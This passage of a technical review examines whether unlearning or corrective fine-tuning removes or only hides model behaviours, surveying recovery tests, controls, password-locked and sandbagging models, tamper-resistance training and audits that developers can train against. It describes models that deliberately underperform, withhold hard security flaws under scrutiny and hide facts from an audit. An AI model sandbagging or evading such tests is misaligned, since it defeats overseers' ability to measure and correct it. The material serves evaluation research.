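The cheating model from He and colleagues seems to offer a simple comparison. Training on about 2,000 examples raised the original model's cheating rate from 26.1% to 70.3%, or 44.2 points. After fine-tuning to correct the cheating, training on the same examples raised the rate from 5.9% to 35.5%, or 29.6 points. The excess recovery, which is the second rise minus the first, is −14.6 points. On these figures, the cheating came back, but the model's earlier training in cheating did not make it easier to relearn.

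The training settings don't match, however: the original model had three passes in batches of 32 (about 188 updates), and the corrected model one pass in batches of 128 (about 16). The comparison depends on what one counts:

| Rise in cheating | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 different examples | 22.1 points | 14.8 points |
| Per 1,000 examples shown, counting repeats | 7.4 points | 14.8 points |
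| Per update | 0.24 points | 1.9 points |

The corrected model looks slower by the first count, twice as fast by the second and eight times as fast by the third. None of these is a fair measure, because a repeated example usually teaches less than a new one, and an update based on 128 examples carries more information than one based on 32. The corrected model's rate also rose unevenly, by only 1.6 points over the first 500 examples and 28 over the next 1,500. The original model may also have learned unevenly, picking up most of its cheating in the first of its three passes. The learning rates started at the same value but followed different schedules. These figures therefore can't show whether the planted habit left any savings. Testing that would require putting the original model through the same single pass in batches of 128.

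The insecure-code experiment does give the original model, which lacked the fault, the same training. The misalignment rate of the model corrected by fine-tuning rose by 3.4 points after 2,000 examples and 11.0 after 18,000, against 11.9 and 25.1 for the original. The excess recovery is about −8 and −14 points at the two stages. The misbehavior returned without savings, since the corrected model regained it more slowly than the original acquired it. The original's rate had also risen more by 18,000 examples under each of the three other judge models.

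The result still doesn't establish that the fault was gone. The correction trained the model on 500 examples of good conduct that the original model didn't get, and those might slow any later training in misbehavior. If traces of the old fault were also speeding up relearning, the two effects would partly cancel out. Training the original model on the same 500 examples before the insecure code would help separate them.

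Another correction, self-generated text recognition, used no examples of good conduct. It trained the faulty model to distinguish its own summaries of news articles from another model's. The table compares the resulting model's misalignment rate with the original model's during training on insecure code.

| Model | Before | 2,000 examples | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 24.2% | 26.5% |
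| Corrected by text recognition | 5.2% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 23.5% | 25.7% |

From 2,000 examples onwards, the two models' misalignment rates are within a point of each other, about what we would expect if the correction had removed the fault and changed nothing else. But the misalignment rate counts only answers that the judge scored below 30 for alignment, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model's average score was 83 before any of this training. The faulty model averaged 66, and 63 after the correction. The correction had therefore removed most of the worst answers without raising the average. The low average may reflect leftover misalignment, or damage from a training task that allowed only the replies "1" and "2". In either case, the two models were not equivalent at the start, and the matching curves did not show this.

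### The minimum set of controls

A recovery test needs at least the following runs and measurements to support a claim that something had remained in the weights.

| Control | Explanation it tests | If it isn't available |
|---|---|---|
| A never-trained reference with the same fine-tuning | The model learned the material afresh | An imitator trained from random weights, or comparable facts the model has never seen |
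| The original model with the same fine-tuning | Practice at the task raised the score | A score on similar questions about retained subjects |
| The treated model fine-tuned on unrelated text | Any training at all would have had this effect | Meaningless text, which costs almost nothing to produce |
| General ability and related knowledge, measured throughout | Fine-tuning repaired a damaged model | No good substitute |
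| Several training runs of each model | The difference is due to chance | A wider margin of error, stated openly |

The tester needs to fine-tune every model on the same data in the same order, with the same settings and the same choice of weights to train. If the tester tries several learning rates, every model should get all of them. Measurements should start before the first update and be frequent early on, when savings may be short-lived. The report should also give the starting scores, preferably on a graded scale as well as a pass rate.

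Without a reference, the tester can still use retraining on T for separate facts, but not for a disposition. A tester who has only the corrected model and a set of bad examples can report that the behavior returned, what training brought it back and how much was needed, but not that the behavior had been there all along.

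## When a test recovers nothing

A recovery test that finds nothing can persuade testers to clear a faulty model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and another team tried to identify them. One model, Oak, sandbagged only on hacking challenges. The testers at first put the chance that it was sandbagging at 93%. They then fine-tuned it on correct answers to reasoning and programming questions, saw no improvement on other tasks, and lowered their estimate to 49%. (The contest's rules set thresholds at 90% and 50%, so the testers probably adjusted both estimates to win.) Training on other subjects had not changed Oak's sandbagging on the hacking challenges.

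At least five explanations fit a negative result, and only the first supports a claim of removal.

| Explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The behavior or knowledge is gone | A never-trained reference makes the same progress under the same training |
| The test was too weak | The test also fails on a model known to be hiding something similar |
| The model resists this kind of training | It learns the material more slowly than a never-trained reference, or longer training and other settings bring the material back |
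| The model is broken | Its general ability, or its knowledge of related permitted subjects, is low too |
| The developer trained the model against the test | A different kind of test, which the developer never used, succeeds |

### Models with a known hidden ability

A test's miss rate is the share of hidden abilities that it fails to bring out:

miss rate = hidden abilities the test failed to recover ÷ hidden abilities tested

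Nobody can calculate how often a test misses hidden abilities in ordinary models, because nobody knows which hidden abilities those models have. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore hid abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned each model to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there, while the tester has to bring it out without the password.

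For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, fine-tuning on one good worked answer often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorize.

When the worked answers came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real level, however many answers were used. Testers may have no better answers to use if the hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to mark the model's own answers, but the model has to get some right before there is anything to reward. It recovered most of the ability to write code but did worse on math, where the locked model was imitating one that could hardly solve any of the problems.

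Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject that had never been locked unlocked much less. The testers faced the second situation with Oak.

These results probably make fine-tuning look more reliable than it is. In an experiment with very small models, unlocking took two to four times as many examples when models had been locked from the start of training as when they had been locked by later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a password is a simple condition, and that their training had made the hidden skill unusually prominent. Some later models were designed to be harder to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one that combines a password lock with circuit breaking, which changes the model's activations as well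 as its words when the password is missing.

### What each test found in the auditing game

Taylor and colleagues made the contest harder by giving the testers five models, only two of which were sandbagging. Cedar, built on Llama-3.3-70B, imitated the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on nearly everything unless the prompt contained a password. Oak, built on the same model, underperformed on the hacking challenges when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation, but did better with two spaces. Two of the three benign models had odd habits, such as switching languages, which the first team had added to cause false alarms.

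In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly and were confident that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could train the models, and they classified two correctly. The table includes results from after the contest, when the testers knew the answers.

| Test | Cedar | Oak | Benign models |
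|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Less improvement than some benign models | 8 points on the hacking challenges | Some improved as much as the sandbaggers |
| Probes for deception | Raised on many tasks | No usable signal | Double negatives set them off |
| Training on one correct answer to the same task | Full recovery | 35 points on the hacking challenges | About 10 points in some cases, and far more at tic-tac-toe |
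| Training on a different task | Strong improvement from most tasks | Almost none | Some improvement |
| Training to stop refusing | None | None | None |

Training on one correct answer to the same task worked on both sandbaggers, but the testers ran out of time before trying it on the hacking challenges. It also overstated what Oak had been hiding, because the password improved Oak's score by only 13 points. And two successes out of two say little about the miss rate. If the method missed 78% of such models, it would still catch both with probability

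(1 − 0.78)² ≈ 5%

so a miss rate that high is only just implausible.

Training to stop refusing had worked on password-locked models in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). Taylor and colleagues point out that such studies often used training data much closer to the test questions. The same method can therefore succeed in one study and fail in another, so readers need to know what training data was used as well as the method's name.

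After the contest, the researchers also added random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt whatever made the models underperform. They divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were not. Choosing the best of several noisy scores pushes the ratio above 1 by chance alone, so a single model's ratio is weak evidence of whether it is sandbagging.

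### When the test lowers the score it should raise

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained a model to search code for security flaws, report the easy ones and withhold the hard ones. They also trained it to keep withholding the hard ones under several of the tests that a suspicious overseer might use. The table shows the share of hard flaws reported by this model, an ordinary model and a password-locked model.

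| Model | Plain request | Ten rounds of prompting by another model | After training on unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 71.2% | 76.5% | 32.0% |
| Password-locked model | 0.7% | 39.2% | 31.4% |
| Model trained against the tests | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The last column shows why a tester should put an ordinary model through the same test. The password-locked model reported 31.4% of the flaws after training. Measured against the ordinary model's original score, that is a recovery of

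31.4 ÷ 71.2 ≈ 44%

which suggests that the test missed more than half of the hidden ability. But the same training cut the ordinary model's score to 32.0%, and 31.4 ÷ 32.0 is 98%. The training had unlocked nearly everything and then damaged it. This ceiling is only approximate, though. In another test, which trained the models on a weaker model's answers to similar questions, the password-locked model ended at 61.4% and the ordinary one at 23.5%.

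The model in the last row still had its knowledge. Its written reasoning, which the testers could not see, named the hard flaws about as often as the ordinary model's did. It also withstood a few tests that the team had left out of its training, so a test may fail even if it is withheld from the developer.

Its resistance had a limit. With six times as much unrelated training, it reported at most 14% of the hard flaws, but with eight times as much, it reported 40%. Training beyond that point made its output incoherent. A tester who stopped at six times the original amount, or who looked only at the end of a long run, would have missed the recovery.

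### Combining several kinds of tampering

No test is best for every model, so Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried 11 tests on each of 65 models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Eight unlearning methods had suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology in versions of Llama-3-8B. Five of the tests searched for prompts that would recover this knowledge. The other six tampered with the model: two altered its activations, one deleted some of its weights, one fine-tuned it on harmless text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers.

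The table gives the best model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions for some of the methods. Guessing would score 25%. Representation rerouting is a form of circuit breaking, and TAR trains a model to withstand retraining. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of longer answers.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt test | Best tampering test | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
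| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Five sophisticated prompt searches recovered almost nothing from the model treated with representation rerouting, but tampering brought it nearly back to its original score. A report based only on the prompt tests would have greatly underestimated how much could be recovered.

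TAR looks like the exception, but its models could barely write. Che and colleagues combine forgetting and damage in one score:

unlearning score = (fall in hazardous accuracy − fall in general usefulness) ÷ (original hazardous accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

The TAR model's hazardous accuracy fell by 42 points and its general usefulness by 38, so its score was (42 − 38) ÷ 45, or about 0.09. Representation rerouting scored 0.96. A model may resist relearning simply because it has lost its fluency.

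Combining the tests also helps to estimate how much untried prompts might recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning tests recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt tests. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompting method kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning recovered at least as much on 60 models. A tester can therefore use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of the most that prompting could recover. It isn't a strict upper limit, since the secret method recovered more on five models and all 65 came from a single original model. Fine-tuning on biology papers may also teach the model some biology, which would make the estimate more cautious.

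Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 tests worked, so a model that withstands all 11 has not passed 11 independent checks. Che and colleagues predicted worst-case prompting best with combinations of different kinds of test. With four tests as predictors, the correlation with the worst case was 0.77 using prompt tests alone and 0.83 when tampering tests were also allowed.

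### How developers train models to resist retraining

Tamper resistance is a model's ability to keep its safeguards, or its lack of certain knowledge, when someone retrains or alters it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defenses meant to provide it. Most are meant to keep harmful training from working. The rest let it work but are meant to make the model useless in the process.

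TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), takes the first approach by rehearsing the attack. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how far its safeguards have weakened. The developer then adjusts the original so that future copies will hold up better, and repeats the cycle many times. In outline, training minimizes

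loss = loss of the released model + λ × loss of the copy after the simulated attack

where the first part covers both safety and ordinary usefulness, and λ sets how much weight resistance gets. Finke and colleagues used the same technique to make their model go on withholding flaws. Tamper resistance can therefore preserve a fault as well as a safeguard, and a model that resists a tester's fine-tuning has not necessarily lost anything.

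The rehearsed attack has to be short because the developer runs it many times. Other defenses are limited in similar ways. Some protect the model only against small changes to its weights or activations, and RepNoise acts only on the activations the model has before release. Once the model is public, an attacker doesn't have to stay within these limits.

### Resistance that depended on the test settings

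The original TAR paper called TAR the first method to withstand a rigorous set of attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). According to Zloczower and colleagues, repeating the attacks with different random seeds, or changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or data, overturned the original conclusions.

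The RepNoise paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), had already acknowledged some of this in an appendix. At the same learning rate, the defense held for three passes through the harmful data with one random seed but failed after one pass with another. The researchers did not average over seeds in the main results because the method was so sensitive to them, so those results alone did not show how easily the defense could fail.

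Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defenses to four open-weight models, fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points. In all 72 runs on defended models, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model reached 0.528.

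"More harmful than at release" is an easy condition to meet, and the smallest rise was only 0.022. One defense, VAA, kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout every run. But before any attack, the defended Zephyr scored 0.425 for general ability, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one, so part of its resistance may have come from damage to the model. With VAA, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while its general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. A tester who measured harmfulness only at the end would have mistaken the model's collapse for the defense working. Each run used a single seed, so small differences between the defenses mean little.

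Standard test suites can make such results easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks and defenses in one toolkit and reports both harmfulness and usefulness after tampering. But a developer can also train against a published suite, so testers still need their own methods.

### Moving the weights away from the original

Resistance might last longer if unlearning moved the weights further. Siddiqui and colleagues, whose image classifiers recovered forgotten photographs after training on retained ones, found that two measurements predicted which unlearned models would resist. One is the distance between the weights before and after unlearning:

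distance = √(sum of the squared changes in all the weights)

The other check is whether a straight path connects the weights of the original and unlearned models. The tester blends the two sets of weights in varying proportions and checks whether each blend still works. If every blend works well, the unlearned model has stayed in the same region as the original, and a little training can bring the removed behavior back. Models that had moved far from the original and produced poor blends resisted this retraining better.

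The team turned this into a training method called weight-space regularization. It adds a reward for distance to the usual aims of unlearning, roughly

loss = loss from unlearning − λ × distance from the original weights

The new methods resisted relearning much better than methods that act only on a model's outputs or activations. They also have an advantage over TAR because they don't rely on simulating a particular attack. The team used a retrained classifier to distinguish resistance to relearning from removal.

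A large change in the weights still doesn't prove removal, because a developer could swap the positions of neurons in a layer, along with their connections, and change the weights a lot without changing what the network computes. The evidence also comes from small classifiers and particular photographs, where the goal of removal is much clearer than it is for a body of knowledge in a language model.

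### Predicting recovery without running the test

An audit that predicted recovery from a model's internals would help a tester judge whether a negative result is likely to last. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) devised one called J-Access in *Measure, Don't Optimize* and applied it to 398 publicly available models. Eight unlearning methods had made these models forget some of TOFU's invented authors.

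The audit begins with questions that concern a forgotten author without giving the name. At several layers in the middle and later parts of the network, it estimates which words the activations would lead to if the remaining layers processed them in the usual way:

word scores = output layer(J × activations)

J is a Jacobian, a grid of numbers that records how much each later activation changes when an earlier one changes slightly, averaged over ordinary text. The author's name counts as accessible if any piece of it is among the ten highest-scoring words at any layer and position checked. The audit uses only questions that the model answers without giving the name, since ordinary tests already catch the cases where it does.

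Even a model that never saw the authors will sometimes produce a match by chance. Song and colleagues therefore place each model on a scale between two others:

J-Access = (unlearned model's rate − retrained model's rate) ÷ (original model's rate − retrained model's rate)

If the name is accessible in 80% of questions for the original model, 20% for the retrained one and 50% for the unlearned one, J-Access is (50 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the unlearned model matches the retrained one, and 1 means it matches the original.

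The median over all 398 models was 0.69, and 85% of them had higher access than the retrained model. The median varied by method, from 0.00 for NPO to 0.88 for RMU and 1.00 for a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know. NPO may not score as well on facts from pretraining, which came back after retraining in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

To see whether the audit could predict recovery, the team fine-tuned a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others, with the retrained model as the reference. The table shows rank correlations with J-Access, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

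| Comparison with J-Access | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Recovery beyond the retrained model's | 0.35 |
| The same, among models unlearned by the same method | 0.45 |
| The same, using words from the answers as well as names | 0.71 |
| Training steps needed for recovery | −0.70 |
| Recovery among models that passed TOFU's forgetting test | 0.18 |

Models with more access recovered faster and further. The last row is the least encouraging, because testers most need a second check on models that pass the ordinary test.

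The audit could not predict which facts would return. Given a fact that returned and one that didn't, the version of the audit that the team had fixed in advance ranked them correctly 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. Ranking facts by the probability the model assigned to the right answer before fine-tuning was slightly more accurate, at 58.2%. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share. If so, the audit measures how firmly the route is blocked, while the details of the later training determine which facts return. Whatever the reason, a low audit score doesn't justify promising that a particular person's details are gone.

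### Training against the audit

If high access predicts recovery, a developer might try to prevent recovery by training the model to score low on the audit. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the unlearning loss that penalizes high access, with three training runs at each penalty strength. They also measured how deeply each model had deleted the facts, using activation patching, a separate method that copies activations from one model into another to see whether they still carry the fact. A score of 1 means the deepest deletion.

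| Model | J-Access | Depth of deletion | Facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Moderate penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, shallow deletion | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| Gradient difference, deep deletion | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |

The penalty lowered the audit score, left the depth of deletion almost unchanged and raised later recovery by about ten points. Song and colleagues conclude that the penalty hid the facts from the audit without deleting them. It reduced J-Access by only 0.12 and made the models somewhat less useful generally, so a different way of applying it might work better. But on this evidence, a low audit score is much weaker evidence of deletion if the developer trained the model to achieve it.

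The table also shows that J-Access is a poor way to compare models unlearned by different methods. The shallow gradient-difference model had slightly lower J-Access than the model trained without a penalty, but it recovered 80.0% of the facts, while the other model recovered 28.3%. Depth of deletion distinguished the two models much better.

### What a credible negative report contains

A negative report should start with a claim narrow enough for the tests to support. "The knowledge is gone" is too broad. "Fine-tuning on up to 600 related facts did not raise accuracy on the other facts above that of a never-trained reference" is something a reader can check. The evidence behind it should include:

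- The same tests on a model with a known hidden ability, ideally one built from the same original model and hiding the same kind of thing. If the tests fail there too, the negative result means very little. The report should say how many such models the tester tried, since a handful can't establish a low miss rate.
- The controls that any recovery test needs, including the never-trained reference, the original model and general ability measured throughout.
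- Recovery and general ability throughout the longest run. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from earlier security research, which is to double the length of the attack and check that it does no better.
- Every kind of test tried, with the strongest result as well as the average across settings and random seeds.
- What the developer knew about the tests, and whether any of them influenced training. At least one test should be of a different kind from those the developer used.

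The tester should also list what there was no time or access to try, such as fine-tuning on the hacking challenges in Oak's case.

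## Weighing a recovery result as evidence

A recovery test rarely settles whether a developer suppressed a behavior or removed it. It makes one of the two more likely, and how much more depends on how often the same result would turn up in each case. The likelihood ratio compares them:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if suppressed ÷ probability of the result if removed

At a ratio of 1, the result is no evidence either way. To use the ratio, write the belief held before the test as odds, so that an even chance is 1 to 1 and a 90% chance is 9 to 1. Then

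odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, a tester initially considers suppression and removal equally likely. The test brings the behavior back in 90% of suppressed cases. The behavior also appears in 30% of removed cases, because fine-tuning sometimes teaches it again. If the behavior returns, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 30, or 3, and the probability of suppression rises from 50% to 75%. If it doesn't return, the ratio is 10 ÷ 70, or one seventh, and the probability falls to 12.5%.

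Better controls might cut the 30% to 5%. A developer might have trained the model against the test, raising the share of suppressed cases that fail to recover from 10% to 60%. The table shows how each change affects the probability of suppression.

| Test | Recovers if suppressed | Recovers if removed | Probability of suppression after a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
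| Good controls | 90% | 5% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Good controls, model trained against the test | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

Controls mostly strengthen positive results. If a model was trained against the test, a positive result is still strong evidence, but a negative result is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

Even odds are often the wrong starting point. In 85% of the unlearned models that Song and colleagues audited, the forgotten names were more accessible than in a retrained model. A tester who therefore starts at 9 to 1 for suppression, and then gets a negative result with good controls, ends up with a 49% probability of suppression.

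Several negative results are stronger evidence than one only if the tests miss the behavior for different reasons. With good controls, one negative result would lower the probability that the behavior remains from 50% to 9.5%, and a second, independent one would lower it to about 1%. If the second test misses exactly the same models as the first, the probability stays at 9.5%. Che and colleagues found that three patterns explained most of the variation among their 11 tests, so multiplying 11 likelihood ratios together would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

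Repeated attempts weaken positive results in a similar way. Suppose a tester tries ten training recipes and reports only the one that worked. If each recipe has an independent 5% chance of producing a false recovery, the chance of at least one false recovery is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The likelihood ratio is then at most 2.5, and the probability of suppression at most 71%.

Testers have to estimate both rates from small samples. Models never trained on a behavior show how often it appears when it wasn't there before, and models with a deliberately hidden ability, such as password-locked models, show how often the test finds one. *Narrow finetuning is different*, a post about models trained on narrow data, lists password-locked models among the cases where results may not carry over to naturally occurring ones, because password-locked models are fragile. If the test would recover only 60%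 of naturally suppressed behaviors instead of 90%, the probability that the behavior is suppressed would be 30% after a negative result with good controls.

There is some evidence that relearning can separate the two cases well. Song and colleagues found that, in models unlearned with RMU, relearning revived 69.5% of the facts after shallow deletion and none after deep deletion. The gap was much the same with gradient difference. However, the calculation treats removal as all or nothing, and a model may have lost half of what it knew. Reporting the amount recovered avoids forcing such a model into either category.

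### Three views of what the tests measure

If retraining a model on the training facts, T, recovers the test facts, Deeb and Roger take this as proof that unlearning had only hidden the information, since nobody could work out the test facts from T. They don't claim that a failure to recover the test facts proves the information is gone. They aim for removal because nobody can try every jailbreak, and a model without the information can't reveal it. They accept that removal may be more than safety strictly requires.

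He and colleagues ask the more practical question of whether a correction will survive later training. They judge it by how far it reduces the behavior, how well it holds up under two stated kinds of further training, and how much general ability it preserves. Their abstract uses the word "removal", but none of these measurements depends on what is left in the weights, so a model could do well on all three and still contain most of what produced the old behavior.

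A third view is that removal is too poorly defined to be the goal for many behaviors and abilities. Triantafillou and colleagues leave general abilities out of their definition when no natural set of training examples accounts for them. Yoon and colleagues point out that making a model "forget" how to help with bombs requires choosing whether to block only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry too. The training data doesn't determine that choice, so someone has to set a policy. They think this work is worth doing but would call it alignment, suppression or editing, and judge it by whether the model follows the policy.

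Their objection doesn't apply to every general ability. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. The resulting skill is general, but removing it has a clear meaning: the model should be no better at mathematics than one trained without that data. A tester would check this with new problems, because the model could refuse the original ones and still have the skill. The same applies to a tendency planted by poisoned data. The objection does apply when nobody can say which data produced the ability or tendency.

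Lee and colleagues avoid having to find that data by describing the unwanted ability with a curated set of examples, which need not come from the training data. They want the model to do badly on these examples even after elicitation, and their ideal is a model that never learned the ability. This makes the goal testable, but someone still has to decide which examples represent the ability.

These positions lead to different conclusions about the insecure-code model in He and colleagues' study. The model gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time before correction, and 1.7% of the time after it was corrected with PEARL and then trained on another 18,000 examples of insecure code. That is an excellent result for durability, but it doesn't establish that the earlier fault is gone, since traces of it may remain. By Yoon and colleagues' definition, it isn't unlearning, because the insecure code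 is a known dataset and a model that had never seen it would be much easier to corrupt.

For separate facts, Deeb and Roger's checks with invented birthdays support their reading of a positive result. What remains in the weights also matters to someone who cares only about durability. Lee and colleagues found that the more of the old weights they destroyed, the better the model resisted relearning. No list of threats is complete, and a model that lacks the information should also withstand unlisted attacks, unless they teach it the information again. The case is much weaker for abilities and dispositions than for separate facts.

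### From knowledge to dispositions

A tendency to deceive is at least as hard to split into independent halves as the ability to write code. A model trained on half of a set of deceptive answers may learn to deceive in general, and so deceive on the other half too. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case of this generalization.

This means that a positive result alone is almost no evidence that the disposition survived. Suppose that training on examples of cheating brings out cheating in 95% of models that still have the disposition and 90% of those that have lost it. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, a positive result raises the probability that the model still has the disposition to only 51%. The tester learns more from how much training it takes to bring out the cheating.

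*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applies this idea to a disposition. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of directions associated with recklessness. Three different edits to the weights failed to remove the disposition to misbehave. If an edit had removed it, the edited model should have needed a larger dose than an unedited model to become misaligned again. In the clearest case, misalignment returned at the same dose, and about 97% of the structure that carried it formed again within the directions the edit had cleared.

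The same experiments make removal harder to define. Nadaf found these directions in the ordinary model, before anyone had trained it to misbehave. Adding them to its activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random direction of the same size had no such effect. A model that was never misaligned therefore already contains much of what produces the misalignment, and restoring it exactly would count as removal but leave the directions in place. Blocking the directions throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. These results come from one model of one size.

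A reference model without the disposition may also be hard to build, even for a developer who controls the data. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, describes an attempt to trace two traits of the Gemini models: doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts. Both traits appeared when another Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the answers came from the training data of Olmo, an open model.

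They then looked at the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on only those prompts removed the confusion about dates, but dropping the prompts from the training data had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. The remaining Gemini answers must have been enough to produce the traits, though the researchers couldn't identify which of their features were responsible.

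Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, report that filtering the training data also barely changed most of the broad behaviors they targeted in Olmo, such as using bold type or presenting both sides of an issue. A developer who deletes the obvious examples and retrains may therefore get a "never-trained" reference model that has the trait anyway. The corrected model would then show little or no excess recovery over the reference, and the tester might wrongly conclude that none of the trait remained in the corrected model.

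Replacing the answers in the training data gives a better reference model than deleting them, though the model also learns from the replacements. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses this kind of control for planted faults. Each control model has the same training settings and random seed as the faulty one, and only the answers in the training data differ. Loss of general ability explained little of the variation in behavior, and almost none for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or discrimination. That makes it more likely that the content of the answers caused the changes.

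Even a convincing recovery may be evidence of an ability rather than a disposition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates what a system can do from its propensities, meaning whether it would use those abilities to undermine human control. Suppose a model stops refusing after fine-tuning and explains how to make a poison. If the fine-tuning data didn't contain the method, the model must have known it or been able to work it out. But it answered because someone asked, as models tend to do before safety training. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model could be misused, but weak evidence that it has harmful aims of its own or would poison anyone given the chance.

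A single misalignment rate can also hide a change in a particular disposition. In a preliminary run for *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), harmful fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-9B lowered the overall share of aligned answers by only 2.6 points, within the margin of error. But the model's scores fell by about 18 points on questions about self-interest and about 16 on questions about accepting oversight, though the second drop was borderline. Because the run measured seven dispositions, one or two could have changed by chance, so the researchers wrote new questions about self-interest and oversight for their main experiments. A recovery test should likewise measure dispositions separately and check any surprising result with new questions.

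In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that the same output can come from different internal organizations, so answers that evaluators approve of don't establish a lasting disposition. Zare wants evidence that the disposition stays stable when the system is disturbed or when its circumstances or incentives change. Fine-tuning is one such disturbance, but a test that used only fine-tuning would leave out changes in circumstances and incentives.

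### Open weights, fine-tuning services and models served unchanged

How a developer releases a model determines which kinds of recovery matter.

| Release | Most relevant test | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The cheapest successful recovery by any method | Outsiders can probably do the same, and the developer can't stop them |
| Fine-tuning service | Training within the limits of the service, especially on harmless data | The service needs better limits, or checks on each customized model |
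| Served unchanged | New prompts and contexts | Users may meet the behavior now if a prompt brought it back; if only training did, the evidence is indirect |

An attacker with open weights has little reason to care whether fine-tuning uncovers old knowledge or teaches it again. The developer needs to know how much total effort the attacker needs, and the reference model that was never trained on the knowledge shows how much effort would be needed even if removal were perfect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that fixes applied after pretraining leave the unwanted abilities in the base model, so developers and attackers end up in an endless contest. It favors filtering the pretraining data instead.

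O'Brien and colleagues make a similar case for filtering, because users of an open model can fine-tune its refusals away. But if Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of around 50 dollars is right, even a model that never had the knowledge may be inexpensive to teach. An attacker still has to find suitable training text, which may be harder.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights and can inspect the customer's data, limit the amount of training and test each customized model before anyone uses it. Recovery through openly harmful examples is less alarming in this setting if the company reliably screens them out. Recovery through harmless data is worse because screening the data would miss it, though testing the finished model could catch it. Yong and Bach found, for example, that training on mathematics or code was enough to make models comply with harmful requests.

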